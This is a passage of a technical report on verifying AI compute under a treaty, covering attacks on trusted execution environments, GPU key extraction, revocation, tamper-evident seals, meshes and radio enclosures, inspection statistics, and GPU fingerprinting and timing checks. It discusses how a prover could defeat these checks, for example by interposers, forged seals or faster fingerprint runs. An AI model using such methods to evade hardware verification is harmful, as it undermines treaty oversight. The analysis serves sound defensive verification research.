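Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings but replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel listed the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and maintained that such attacks are out of scope. After the two earlier attacks, Intel had pointed to a 2021 paper in which it described these limits, and had decided against an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

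The security writer Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to guard against. The chipmakers say their hardware doesn't protect against an owner with physical access. That is a reasonable answer for cloud customers, who can choose an operator they trust with physical security. But a treaty verifier can't choose the operator, so for treaty verification the chipmakers' answer supports the critics.

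NVIDIA's position was less clear. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, listed "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. One stated goal was to stop interposers on memory connections such as DDR from leaking data or code, but the paper left protection of the host's memory to Intel and AMD. TEE.fail used an interposer on the host's memory. The attack looks basic judging by its price, but Intel and AMD count it as out of scope.

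Some design changes would help. As additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, Intel recommends a memory integrity mode available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. But Intel also lists those generations as affected by TEE.fail, whose device only reads data, so a check for altered data would not obviously stop it. Chuang and colleagues trace the problem to the way server processors encrypt memory. Intel told them that no update could change this on current processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

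They also describe how some blockchain projects have responded, with users accepting evidence only from machines in a secure cloud or from particular processors they know to be in a safe place. Intel likewise suggests that operators use their processors' certificates to show which machines they control. This would help a customer avoid an unknown operator, but it would help a treaty verifier much less, because the verifier doesn't trust the prover's building.

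### What researchers have shown on AI chips

TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation without breaking into a GPU. That leaves open whether an owner could copy the key inside the AI chip itself.

In the H100, this is a unique identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. Nertney writes that NVIDIA then destroys every other copy. At each full reset, the chip generates a second key for signing its reports and certifies it with the identity key. Someone who copied the identity key could therefore certify signing keys of their own. Chuang and colleagues did something similar with Intel's keys in TEE.fail, but they report no such result for an H100.

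Other researchers have found weaknesses nearer the GPU. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that used only software to disturb a workstation GPU's memory. It recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, but the key was short-lived and belonged to a user's program. *FATCAT* (2026), a paper on fault attacks, records that vulnerabilities were reported to NVIDIA on 9 October 2026 and that NVIDIA acknowledged the report ten days later. An acknowledgement doesn't confirm a flaw, but it would be unwise to assume that fault attacks threaten only simpler chips.

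Outsiders also have trouble judging how strong NVIDIA's protection is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from incomplete documents. Only one component, a piece of driver software, was open source, and the paper offers only reasoned guesses about some of the others. It also identifies security problems, which were reported to NVIDIA.

The claim that an owner could copy a GPU's identity key therefore rests mostly on evidence from other chips. O'Gara and colleagues give reasons why copying the key could be easier or harder than on those chips. Side-channel techniques keep improving, and newer ones use machine learning to defeat established defences. The tools that chip factories need for finding and correcting faults also help attackers. But the smaller features and extra layers of modern chips make a particular circuit harder to find and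 reach. Engineers have not yet tested the usual anti-tamper methods extensively on high-performance AI chips.

Given this record, a verifier would be rash to assume that a state could not steal the keys. But it is too early to estimate how much stealing one would cost.

### What one stolen key buys

Copying a single GPU's key gains a prover little if the verifier keeps a register of chips. If the register lists 10,000 GPUs, each with its own public key, a prover who copies one key can send false answers for only that GPU and use the real chip for something else. At the B300 speed that Yin and Wang measured, that chip would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

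To reach the threshold in 74 days, the prover has to hide 1,000 chips. This takes about 1,000 keys because the verifier uses the register to check that valid answers come from different chips. Without that check, the prover could use one key to answer for all of them.

To extract 1,000 keys, a team of experts might need a year to work out the method, but they do that only once. After that, each additional chip adds to the cost, which depends on the time and equipment needed per chip and on how many chips the attack ruins. A method that destroys the chip is of little use, because the prover gets the key but loses the chip it wanted to run.

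Chip prices suggest a rough ceiling on what a prover would pay to copy a chip's key. Baker and colleagues cite $30,000 for an H100, so a thousand cost about $30 million. If copying a key costs more than buying another chip, a prover who can get unregistered chips would do better to buy them. Making keys harder to copy would then add little security, and the verifier should focus on finding hidden data centres.

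The one-key-per-chip rule fails when many chips depend on the same secret. All machines in Secret, a blockchain network, share one master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking a single machine, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. AI chips with separate identity keys avoid this mistake, but their certificates all depend on the manufacturer's certificate authority. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue certificates for chips that don't exist.

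A weak link between components also lowers the number of keys the prover needs. If one host processor attests to the software on an eight-GPU server, the prover needs 125 processor keys to falsify that part of the evidence for 1,000 GPUs. It might need fewer if the verifier doesn't record which GPUs belong to which host. A treaty register should therefore list processors as well as GPUs, and record which belong together.

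### Revocation

The standard remedy for a stolen key is revocation, in which the manufacturer withdraws the key's certificate and verifiers stop accepting it.

But somebody has to notice the theft first. When a thief copies a bank card, the cardholder sees strange payments and calls the bank. In the treaty case, the chip's owner is the thief and has every reason to keep quiet. The signed answers won't reveal the theft, though the verifier might still learn of it from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, or because the same key turns up in two places at once.

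If researchers publish a physical attack that works on a whole type of chip, the manufacturer could revoke every certificate for that type, but this would also shut out honest owners. A verifier shouldn't count on revocation from a manufacturer that calls such attacks out of scope, as Intel and AMD do. The verifier could keep its own list of chip types it doesn't trust, but it would then have to decide when published research is serious enough to disqualify a rival's entire cluster.

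If the verifier learns only later that the prover copied a chip's key, and doesn't know when, it can't rely on any earlier statement signed with that key. Revoking the chip's certificate doesn't stop the chip from computing, unless it needs a licence to run. The verifier knows which chip to investigate but still has to find out what it has been doing.

NVIDIA allows local verification in data centres that stay off outside networks, but Nertney warns that local data about revoked certificates may be out of date. A treaty verifier could avoid this by carrying the signed answers out of the building and checking them elsewhere.

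Failed checks don't always mean tampering, either. NVIDIA has warned that some of its Hopper GPUs can fail attestation after an official memory repair. The repair permanently switches off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements, and older drivers don't recognise the new values. A verifier that revoked every chip that failed would punish some owners for having their hardware repaired.

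### RAND's six challenges

Stolen keys are part of a broader case that Baker and colleagues make in their RAND paper. They list six reasons, based partly on interviews with experts, why it is hard to trust the security features of AI chips. They also record evidence against this case.

1. The track record is mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA are among the companies whose secure boot has failed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. The main counter-example is the iPhone. Ways around its secure boot were common in the early to mid-2010s, but the publicly known ones now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update.
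2. Chipmakers neglect some good security practices. The experts told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. NVIDIA stated that it had no programme of rewards for people who report flaws. Its GPUs also lack a part of the chip reserved entirely for security, which many of the experts recommended. Intel, however, has had partnerships for outside security reviews.
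3. Security often costs speed or delays a release. One expert said that it is very hard to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for it.
4. The verifier may not trust the companies that designed and made the chip.
5. The prover controls the chip's surroundings, which allows both physical and digital attacks. Tamper-evident cameras and more secure designs could counter some of these.
6. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, although they can fix some firmware flaws with an update. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

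The iPhone is the most relevant counter-example, because the person holding it may also be the attacker. It suggests that a company can make secure boot much stronger through years of effort. But the evidence covers only publicly known attacks, and a state may have secret ones. Even if secure boot blocks unapproved software, someone may still be able to copy a key.

Baker and colleagues regard the first two challenges as current or historical problems and the other four as inherent. Better testing and a dedicated security module would deal with much of the second. The inherent problems are worst for on-chip verification because the same chip does the work and checks it. A verifier who wants stronger security has to delay, redesign or replace the chips, which are the most expensive part of the data centre, and this goes against the commercial interests of everyone involved. Separate monitoring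 devices could be simpler and come from suppliers that both sides trust, although dedicated security devices have a poor record too.

They expect that, without a major effort, on-chip checks will have irreparable flaws that a prover could exploit, but they say existing chips might turn out to be secure enough. TEE.fail makes that hard to believe of the server processors that GPU attestation depends on. The identity key inside the GPU may still be secure enough, but anyone who wants to rely on it would first have to let skilled attackers try to copy one.

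## Whether tampering can be made to leave a mark

A prover who copies a chip's key through a side channel may leave the chip looking untouched, but usually has to bring instruments close to the hardware to do it. If the chip sits behind a barrier that records every opening, inspectors can check the barrier for damage, and it matters much less whether the chip itself shows a mark.

The barrier has to reveal even brief tampering. According to an account that Schneier reproduces, the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. If the prover removes the interposer before an inspector arrives the next day, the inspector may find nothing wrong with the processor, but should find a broken seal if the server was in a sealed box.

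### What a barrier misses

A barrier records people and tools going in, but emissions can still get out. The hardware designer bunnie points out in *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* that even a good seal gives no evidence of side-channel attacks that don't require opening the case. The prover also supplies the electricity, so it can measure a server's power draw without touching the enclosure.

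Shielding and filters reduce the signals that escape. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting valuable AI models, includes radio shielding and power conditioning. Some researchers worry about hidden messages as well as stolen keys. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways that data could leave a supposedly isolated building and defences that could be added later. The evidence that anyone can copy a GPU's key even from beside the chip is thin, and copying it from outside a shielded box should be much harder.

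Repairs create another gap in tamper detection because they provide an innocent reason for a broken seal. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, and 5% of the servers need opening each year. That makes 625 openings, or almost two a day. The verifier has to watch each repair or treat the server as a new, unproven machine afterwards.

A barrier also fails if the prover can restore it before the inspector arrives, for example by replacing a broken seal with an identical one.

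A barrier gives no evidence of tampering that happened before it was installed. A prover that has owned its GPUs for three years could already have copied their keys. Creating a new key inside the sealed enclosure would help, but NVIDIA fixes the H100's identity key at manufacture, so the enclosure would need a key of its own.

### Seals and cameras

The simplest seal is a sticker over a case screw. According to bunnie, an attacker can easily replace it with a duplicate, and even holographic stickers aren't hard to get with the right contacts. A better seal has a random pattern, such as the fibres in paper or the glitter in nail polish painted over a seam. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they apply the seal and check it against the photograph at each visit, so a forger has to reproduce that particular pattern.

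Inspectors also have to be able to see the seal. Entrust, which makes devices for storing cryptographic keys, explains in *Physical Security* that the epoxy around one of its modules would count as tamper-evident if anyone could inspect it. A sealed outer case hides the epoxy, so Entrust counts it only as tamper-resistant. The same would apply to a coated GPU inside a sealed server.

Petrie and Aarne think data centres could fairly easily adopt the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring, and note that most already have cameras. They concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but doubt that a prover could break the seals on a large share of its chips unnoticed. Their doubt is plausible if every seal has its own random pattern, but less so for standard stickers, because a prover who can forge one can probably forge a thousand.

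Cameras record tampering as it happens, so the evidence survives even if the prover puts everything back. But a camera that shows a technician opening a rack may not show what the technician does inside it. The verifier also needs to know that the footage is real and complete, even though the prover controls the building's lights, power and network. A verifier that ignores camera outages shorter than five minutes leaves time for a three-minute attack.

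Recent work on cameras that monitor themselves could help. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a detector that checks the video for signs of a blocked lens and attaches diagnostic information to every alarm. It prioritizes limiting false alarms over maximizing detections. However, the design treats tampering as a kind of sensor fault, and deliberate deception by a state is harder to detect than a fault.

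### Meshes and radio waves

A security mesh is a thin electrical conductor that zigzags through the walls of an enclosure. A circuit monitors the conductor's resistance or capacitance (how much charge it holds), and a drill or probe that disturbs the conductor changes the reading. Other sensors can detect light, radiation, or unusual temperatures and voltages.

Meshes work well around small devices, but are difficult to extend to a server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, describe them as costly, potentially brittle and impossible to open and seal again. They tested an alternative that uses radio waves. One antenna inside a metal case sends a signal and another receives it after it has bounced off everything inside. A foreign object changes the bounces, and the system raises an alarm when

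D(current response, reference response) > T

D measures how much the two responses differ, from 0 for identical to nearly 1 for very different. Lowering the threshold, T, catches smaller intrusions but also triggers more false alarms from harmless changes, such as the processor warming up.

For ten days, a robot pushed a metal needle 1 millimetre thick 40 millimetres into a running server at 117 positions while the server's workload varied. With the alarm threshold set so that no normal measurement triggered an alarm, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

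These are good results for a first prototype, but they cover only the part of the server that the antennas reached. The needle could enter at 170 positions, and Staat and colleagues left out most of the rest because changes there barely affected the signal. They tested only metal needles, in a server with two ordinary processors. They also chose the threshold from the same measurements it was then used to classify, which partly explains the absence of false alarms.

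Fans make tampering harder to detect because they affect the radio signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in a desktop computer with a thinner needle and a much narrower radio band, then added a board of 64 small reflectors tuned to reduce the fan's effect.

| Setup | False alarms | Missed needles |
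|---|---|---|
| Fan off, untuned reflectors | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, higher threshold, tuned reflectors | 0% | 23% |

An attacker who knew exactly how an enclosure responds to radio waves might be able to mask an intrusion. Changing the reflectors at random makes that response unpredictable, and under favourable settings such an attacker evaded detection less than 10% of the time. But a single desktop fan ruined the untuned system, and a GPU server needs far more cooling.

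Other designs are further from use in a GPU server. Götte and Scheuermann built a proof of concept for a security module that spins constantly, which makes it hard to insert a probe. A server connected to coolant pipes would be a poor candidate for this design.

The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In an undated job advertisement, jonathan h writes that the company's product prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, and that its engineers design parts including sensor layers and conductive traces. There appear to be no public test results supporting this claim. A TamperSec researcher co-wrote the 2026 paper *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, but it is about recognising chips by their manufacturing differences.

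### Enclosures that lose their key

If an enclosure erases its keys when breached, a verifier can detect the breach because the chip can't sign an answer to the next challenge. In Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG design, the enclosure wipes every secret on the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the signing key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any chip that stops sending it.

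The enclosure has to erase the key before the attacker can copy it. Petrie and Aarne think some attacks require a response time closer to milliseconds. The radio prototype took 250 milliseconds for one measurement with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips, although its designers hadn't tried to make it fast. The sensors also need a battery, because an attacker could otherwise unplug the server first. Staat and colleagues say the system must treat even a temporary loss of the monitor's power as a breach.

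A chip that has lost its key can still compute, so the prover could blame the loss on a false alarm, remove the chip from the register and use it secretly. To prevent this, the enclosure could also disable the chip, for example by permanently altering thousands of tiny switches in it. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Florentine F, 2025) tested physical destruction on older NVIDIA GPUs with mixed results and left safe containment to future work.

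An enclosure can also generate its key from its own physical irregularities. A physically unclonable function (PUF) measures tiny differences that arise in manufacturing and turns them into a number. In an enclosure PUF, the differences could be in the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall:

1. At each start, a circuit measures the mesh and computes the key from the readings.
2. The device uses the key to sign messages or unlock its data, and doesn't store it after the power goes off.
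3. If someone has cut the wall, the readings differ and the circuit can no longer compute the key.

No battery is necessary, because damage done while the server is unplugged still changes the next reading. Replacing the wall wouldn't restore the key, since the new wall would have different irregularities.

Petrie and Aarne point out several limits. Generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device unless the device also has active sensors. While the device is using the key, the key passes along wires and sits in memory, where a probe might read it, so the wall has to ensure that a probe can't reach those parts without destroying the PUF. Losing the key also doesn't stop the chip from running unless the chip needs something that only the key can unlock. If every chip uses the same firmware for this, one leaked copy could unlock them all.

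Petrie and Aarne present enclosure PUFs as a design option but give no test results for one around an AI chip. Researchers have built such covers for circuit boards, but Staat and colleagues say the covers can't easily be extended to a whole system. The circuit would also have to compute the same key whether the server is cold or hot.

### What a FIPS 140 certificate shows

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that store keys and encrypt data, has four levels of security. Staat and colleagues explain that devices at level 3 and above should detect physical attacks and respond by erasing their secrets.

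Devices that meet these levels differ widely. An Amazon key-storage device with level 3 physical security has a hard metal case, a removable cover and an internal switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767 card, certified at level 4, sits in an envelope with a mesh and constantly monitors its voltage and temperature. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices certified at level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. One is a server that HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines* calls the world's first cloud-ready server with a level 4 certificate.

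A certificate is good evidence that a design met the standard's requirements, but it doesn't show that a particular unit is still intact or that a state couldn't break into it. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the level 4 devices, though someone had broken an older IBM model. They said it was unclear how well these devices would withstand state-backed attackers. Makers keep their defences secret, so outsiders have little information for judging them.

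The certificate also applies only to what is inside the tested boundary. A level 4 key-storage card plugged into a GPU server protects its own keys but not the GPU. Protecting the GPU requires putting the boundary around it, which makes cooling a problem.

### Fitting an enclosure around a GPU

An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so eight of them produce 9.6 kilowatts. All of that heat has to leave the enclosure without giving tools a way in. The barriers also differ in how much power and maintenance they need:

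| Barrier | Power | Cooling | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | None | Little effect on a lid or screw | New seal after each opening |
| Camera | Constant, with a backup | No effect | Has to show the work clearly |
| Mesh with sensors | Battery for when the server is off | Heat has to pass through the wall | Usually needs a new enclosure |
| Radio | Battery for when the server is off | Fans and heat disturb the signal | Can reopen, then needs a new reference measurement |
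| Enclosure PUF | Only while computing the key | Heat may disturb the readings | Cutting the wall destroys the key |

Petrie and Aarne describe two places for the barrier. It can go between the chip and its cooling plate, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat well, or it can surround both, in which case the heat has to get through it.

With air cooling, the wall needs openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside, and using radio to detect any change in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, pipes could run through the wall, or the liquid could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall. Keeping the liquid inside looks best for a verifier because no coolant has to cross the wall, but a leak would force someone to break the enclosure open. All of these are proposals without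 test results.

Cost may be less of an obstacle. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers could accept a 5% increase if regulations required it, which is $1,500 on a $30,000 GPU.

### How many chips to inspect

The earlier formula for random inspections also works for a larger cluster. With *f* again the fraction of chips that the prover has altered, and *s* (previously *d*) the chance that an inspector recognises one, *n* inspections give:

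P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

Suppose a prover has altered 1% of its 100,000 chips and the verifier wants a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | 299 |
| *s* = 0.2 | 1,497 |
| *s* = 0 | No number is enough |

A barrier helps because it raises *s* for attacks that leave the chip itself unmarked. If such an attack requires breaking a seal, and inspectors notice a broken seal half the time, *s* is 0.5 and about 600 inspections are enough.

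The formula holds only if inspectors' mistakes are independent, meaning that missing one altered chip doesn't make an inspector more likely to miss the next. They may not be. Suppose inspectors can recognise one kind of tampering in five, and the prover uses a single kind throughout. If inspectors can't recognise that kind, every inspection fails, so even 1,497 inspections give only a 20% chance of success overall. The verifier would do better to spend money on finding out which attacks its inspectors miss than on sending more inspectors.

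False alarms are a problem as well. Let *a* be the chance that an untouched enclosure looks damaged, perhaps after a clumsy repair. Then the chance that an alarm is real is

*fs* ÷ (*fs* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

With *f* and *a* both at 1% and *s* at 0.2, this comes to about 17%. The 1,497 inspections would produce about three true alarms and 15 false ones. Those odds are too low to justify one government accusing another of breaking a treaty. A more thorough second test could settle most cases. If it detects 90% of real tampering and wrongly flags 1% of untouched enclosures, about 95% of the enclosures that fail both tests will have been tampered with, as long as the two tests don't make the same mistakes.

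Automatic sensors need to be far more reliable because they measure continuously. The ten-day radio test covered one server, and a cluster of 12,500 servers accumulates 1,250 times that much running time every day. Even one false alarm per server per year would mean 34 a day across the cluster. If each alarm erased the keys for eight GPUs, the verifier would have to investigate 274 silent GPUs a day, and a prover could easily hide a real breach among them.

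Tampering that the prover reverses before a visit is even harder to catch. If the prover opens each of the 1,000 chips' enclosures for one day a year and restores everything perfectly, fewer than three are open at any time, as in the earlier laboratory example. The verifier would need about 109,000 inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one, more than one for every chip in the cluster. If the prover can't restore the seals, all 1,000 eventually have a mark and 299 inspections are again enough. A lasting mark therefore makes tampering much easier to catch, even if inspectors sometimes overlook it.

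The verifier can spread those 299 inspections over a year, at about 25 a month. It should pick chips at random each time, including ones it has already inspected, because otherwise the prover would know which chips were safe to open. Unannounced visits matter most when the prover can undo the tampering, since a week's notice would give it time to do so.

### Securing the building or the server

Petrie and Aarne note that larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop because they don't have to fit a particular chip. At the extreme, the enclosure is a whole data centre. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed combining attestation with verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access. He said much of the technology existed in some form but still needed research and precise standards before a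 treaty could refer to it.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a secure building constructed to US intelligence-community rules, with entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another, protected cable routes and shielded racks. But the standard is meant to protect AI models from theft, which the operator also wants to prevent. Under a treaty, the prover would hire the guards and keep the door records, so the verifier would need its own cameras and seals, or joint control of the doors.

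Technicians also have good reasons to be inside, so even a perfect record of who entered would not show whether one of them spent three minutes on something other than repairs. A sealed server keeps even technicians away from the chips.

The drawback is that the enclosure may have to be opened to repair failed hardware. If each GPU has a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year, an enclosure with eight GPUs has a 34% chance of needing to be opened that year, and one with 72 has a 97% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the enclosure can stay closed after a few failures. This is easier in racks like NVIDIA's, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in grids like Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

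Individual enclosures also force the prover to risk detection more often. To copy keys from 1,000 GPUs, it would have to open 125 eight-GPU servers. If each breach had a 2% chance of leaving a mark that the verifier eventually found, the verifier would have a 92% chance of finding at least one, again assuming independence. If the only protection were a guarded building, a team that got in unnoticed could work on one server after another.

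A prover who won't let foreign engineers move freely around its cluster may also find sealed servers easier to accept. Its own staff could wheel the chosen servers to a room near the entrance for inspection. Repairs could be done in the same room, under cameras that both sides control, so the verifier wouldn't need to film the rest of the building in as much detail.

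## Whether a chip can be recognised without a stored key

Copying a chip is much harder than copying its key. No factory makes two GPUs exactly alike, so a verifier who could measure the differences remotely could recognise a chip even after someone had stolen its key. An enclosure PUF uses the irregularities of a wall in the same way, but this method uses those of the GPU itself, so the server needs no extra parts.

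Another approach is to set a task so demanding that only a genuine GPU doing no other work could finish it in time. This tests whether the chip is free but doesn't identify which chip it is.

### Registering a chip and challenging it

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel start with the problem of checking a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the device answering is nearby. A stored key then has to prove that this device is the right chip. If the prover has copied the key, it can leave a decoy to answer and move the real chip abroad.

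Tee and Happel would replace the key with a fingerprint, a set of measurements that differs from chip to chip. To register a chip before the manufacturer sells it, the verifier runs a fingerprinting program on it and stores the results. To verify the chip after the sale, the server has it run the program again, compares the new fingerprint with the stored ones, and checks how long the chip took to respond.

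The program also takes a seed, a number that changes what it measures, so the same chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed. The server uses each seed only once, like a nonce, so the prover can't resend a saved fingerprint. The number of possible seeds must also be far too large for the prover to collect all the fingerprints in advance.

This makes fingerprints less convenient than signatures. A verifier can check a signature on any nonce, but can check a fingerprint only for a seed it has already tried on that chip. One challenge an hour for a year would use 8,760 seeds. With eight registration runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's test, and 2.9 seconds per run, registering one chip would take about 56 hours. The prover also can't host the registration, because it could record the seeds and answers. GPUs already in the prover's data centre would have to be moved to a machine the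 verifier trusts.

### How a race identifies a chip

A data-centre GPU contains more than a hundred processing units that work in parallel. Tee and Happel's program makes them race to update a shared counter. Each unit reads the counter and adds one to it, so the number it reads gives its place in the order of arrival. Tiny physical differences affect this order, and the orders from many rounds form the fingerprint. The seed determines which part of each unit is used in each round and how long it waits before it starts.

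To compare two fingerprints *x* and *y*, the server adds up the differences between their entries:

D(*x*, *y*) = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

It then picks the registered fingerprint with the smallest D.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs from a cloud provider. They ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of 2 seeds, or 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registration and two as later challenges, and averaged the results over the possible splits.

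A single challenge run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). The errors came from occasional runs that differed a lot from others on the same chip. Using the better match from two runs raised the figure to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate check on 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

### From 24 chips to a whole cluster

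These intervals show how much the result might vary if the same 24 chips ran the program again. They are little help in predicting the result for a cluster of 100,000 chips, because every added chip is another that could be mistaken for one of the others. There are 276 pairs among 24 chips and about 5 billion among 100,000.

Suppose that, for each wrong chip, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a reading is closer to that chip's record than to the right chip's. With *N* chips, the chance of picking the right one is roughly (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ⁻¹. That is 99.8% for 24 chips, 37% for 10,000 and less than 0.01% for 100,000, so an almost perfect result in a test on 24 chips doesn't show that the method would work on 10,000.

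A treaty verifier's task is easier because it knows which chip it challenged and only has to decide whether the answer fits that chip's record. But a prover could search its own stock for a chip that gives similar answers. Using several seeds per check would help if chips that look alike on one seed differ on the next. Tee and Happel also expect that larger groups of chips will need more fingerprints per chip.

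Older methods did much worse on large groups. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes a way for websites to recognise a visitor's GPU, which was right up to 95.8% of the time among 10 identical computers in a laboratory. On data from 2,550 volunteers' devices, accuracy fell to 23–29%, and to 5–9% when the program had only a few earlier readings of each device. Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, introduced the race that Tee and Happel later refined, and reached 70% accuracy with a pool of 500 devices. Both methods ran in a web browser, which gives less control over the GPU than a verifier would have. The refined version may well scale better, but confirming this would require testing it on thousands of identical chips.

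### Ageing, heat and imitation

A fingerprint also has to stay the same for years. Tee and Happel list the effects of ageing, transport, restarts and temperature as open questions, and other studies answer them only in part. In a 24-day test of *DRAWNAPART*, accuracy declined slightly in one browser and held steady in another. When its developers swapped the processors of two computers, each fingerprint moved with its processor, which is good evidence that the fingerprints came from the chips. Hohentanner and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable under various conditions across more than 2 million fingerprints.

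Heavy load can change the finer details of a chip's timing pattern. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed how long each of a GPU's 142 processing units took to fetch data from a shared cache. Two L40s had nearly the same average time but different patterns, and a classifier always told them apart. The average for each unit barely moved during an hour at full load. However, a program trained on an idle chip to identify individual units was right only 8.5% of the time under load, against 91.4% after retraining. A verifier might therefore need separate records for idle and busy chips. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, extended the load test to six hours on one chip of another type and found that the pattern held, but a treaty would need it to hold for years.

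This cache pattern has no seed, so a prover who had measured it once could send a saved copy. Alpay and Alpay designed their version for customers of rented GPUs. They say it works with cooperative hosts and is not tamper-proof.

Seeds prevent this only if the prover can't simulate the chip well enough to calculate new answers in time. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of the GPU's internals, so they can't rule out such a simulation. They suggest having experts repeatedly try to break the scheme, and keeping several fingerprinting programs so that the prover never knows which will come next. The verifier would have to register every chip with each program beforehand.

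Even a slightly faster program would undermine the location check. Light in a glass fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond. If the prover made the 2.9-second program run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. Alpay and Alpay timed plain network replies from public measuring points and placed one rented GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed site.

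### Tasks that fill the chip

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests four tasks for cases where the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor the host it is attached to. The verifier sends a task with fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long it took to arrive. If another program is using the same part of the chip, the answer should come late.

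| Task | What it occupies | What a late answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | Other work is competing for them, or the search was unlucky |
| Compute long chains of squarings, each using the last result | General-purpose cores | Other work is using the same cores |
| Solve puzzles made of large matrix multiplications | Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | An AI model may be running, or the search was unlucky |
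| Hash random data that fills most of the GPU's memory | Memory | The data has moved elsewhere to make room |

The time a search takes depends on luck, because it can end on the first try or the millionth. An idle GPU will take more than three times its average time on about 5% of such puzzles, so the verifier has to average the times over many puzzles. The chains of squarings take a much more predictable time.

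Monfared and colleagues ran the hash search and the squarings on an older T4 GPU, and the matrix and memory tasks on an H100. Answer times shifted when a language model ran on the same chip. The memory task gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of random data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was on the GPU. The challenges came at random intervals of up to two minutes so that a prover couldn't put the data back just before each one. A model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit beside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and delayed the answer.

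But an honest operator also loses the use of those 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of an H100's memory, for as long as the checks continue. The test therefore suits chips that the prover declares idle better than chips that are supposed to be working. Monfared and colleagues compared the GPU's memory only with the host's. The NVLink connection to a neighbouring GPU is about seven times as fast as the connection to the host, so keeping data there might cause a delay of only about 50 milliseconds.

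Monfared and colleagues set no formal threshold for when an answer counts as late, and they report no rates of false alarms or missed cheating. They describe the timings as signals of use, not proof that the GPU did a particular computation.

### Checking software with a stopwatch

Timing can also show whether someone has altered a program. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) built *SAGE*, a form of attestation for GPUs that needs no secret in the chip. The verifier sends the GPU a program that computes a checksum of its own code, mixed with a random challenge. If someone has changed the code, either the checksum is wrong or the GPU needs extra instructions to get it right, which delay the answer.

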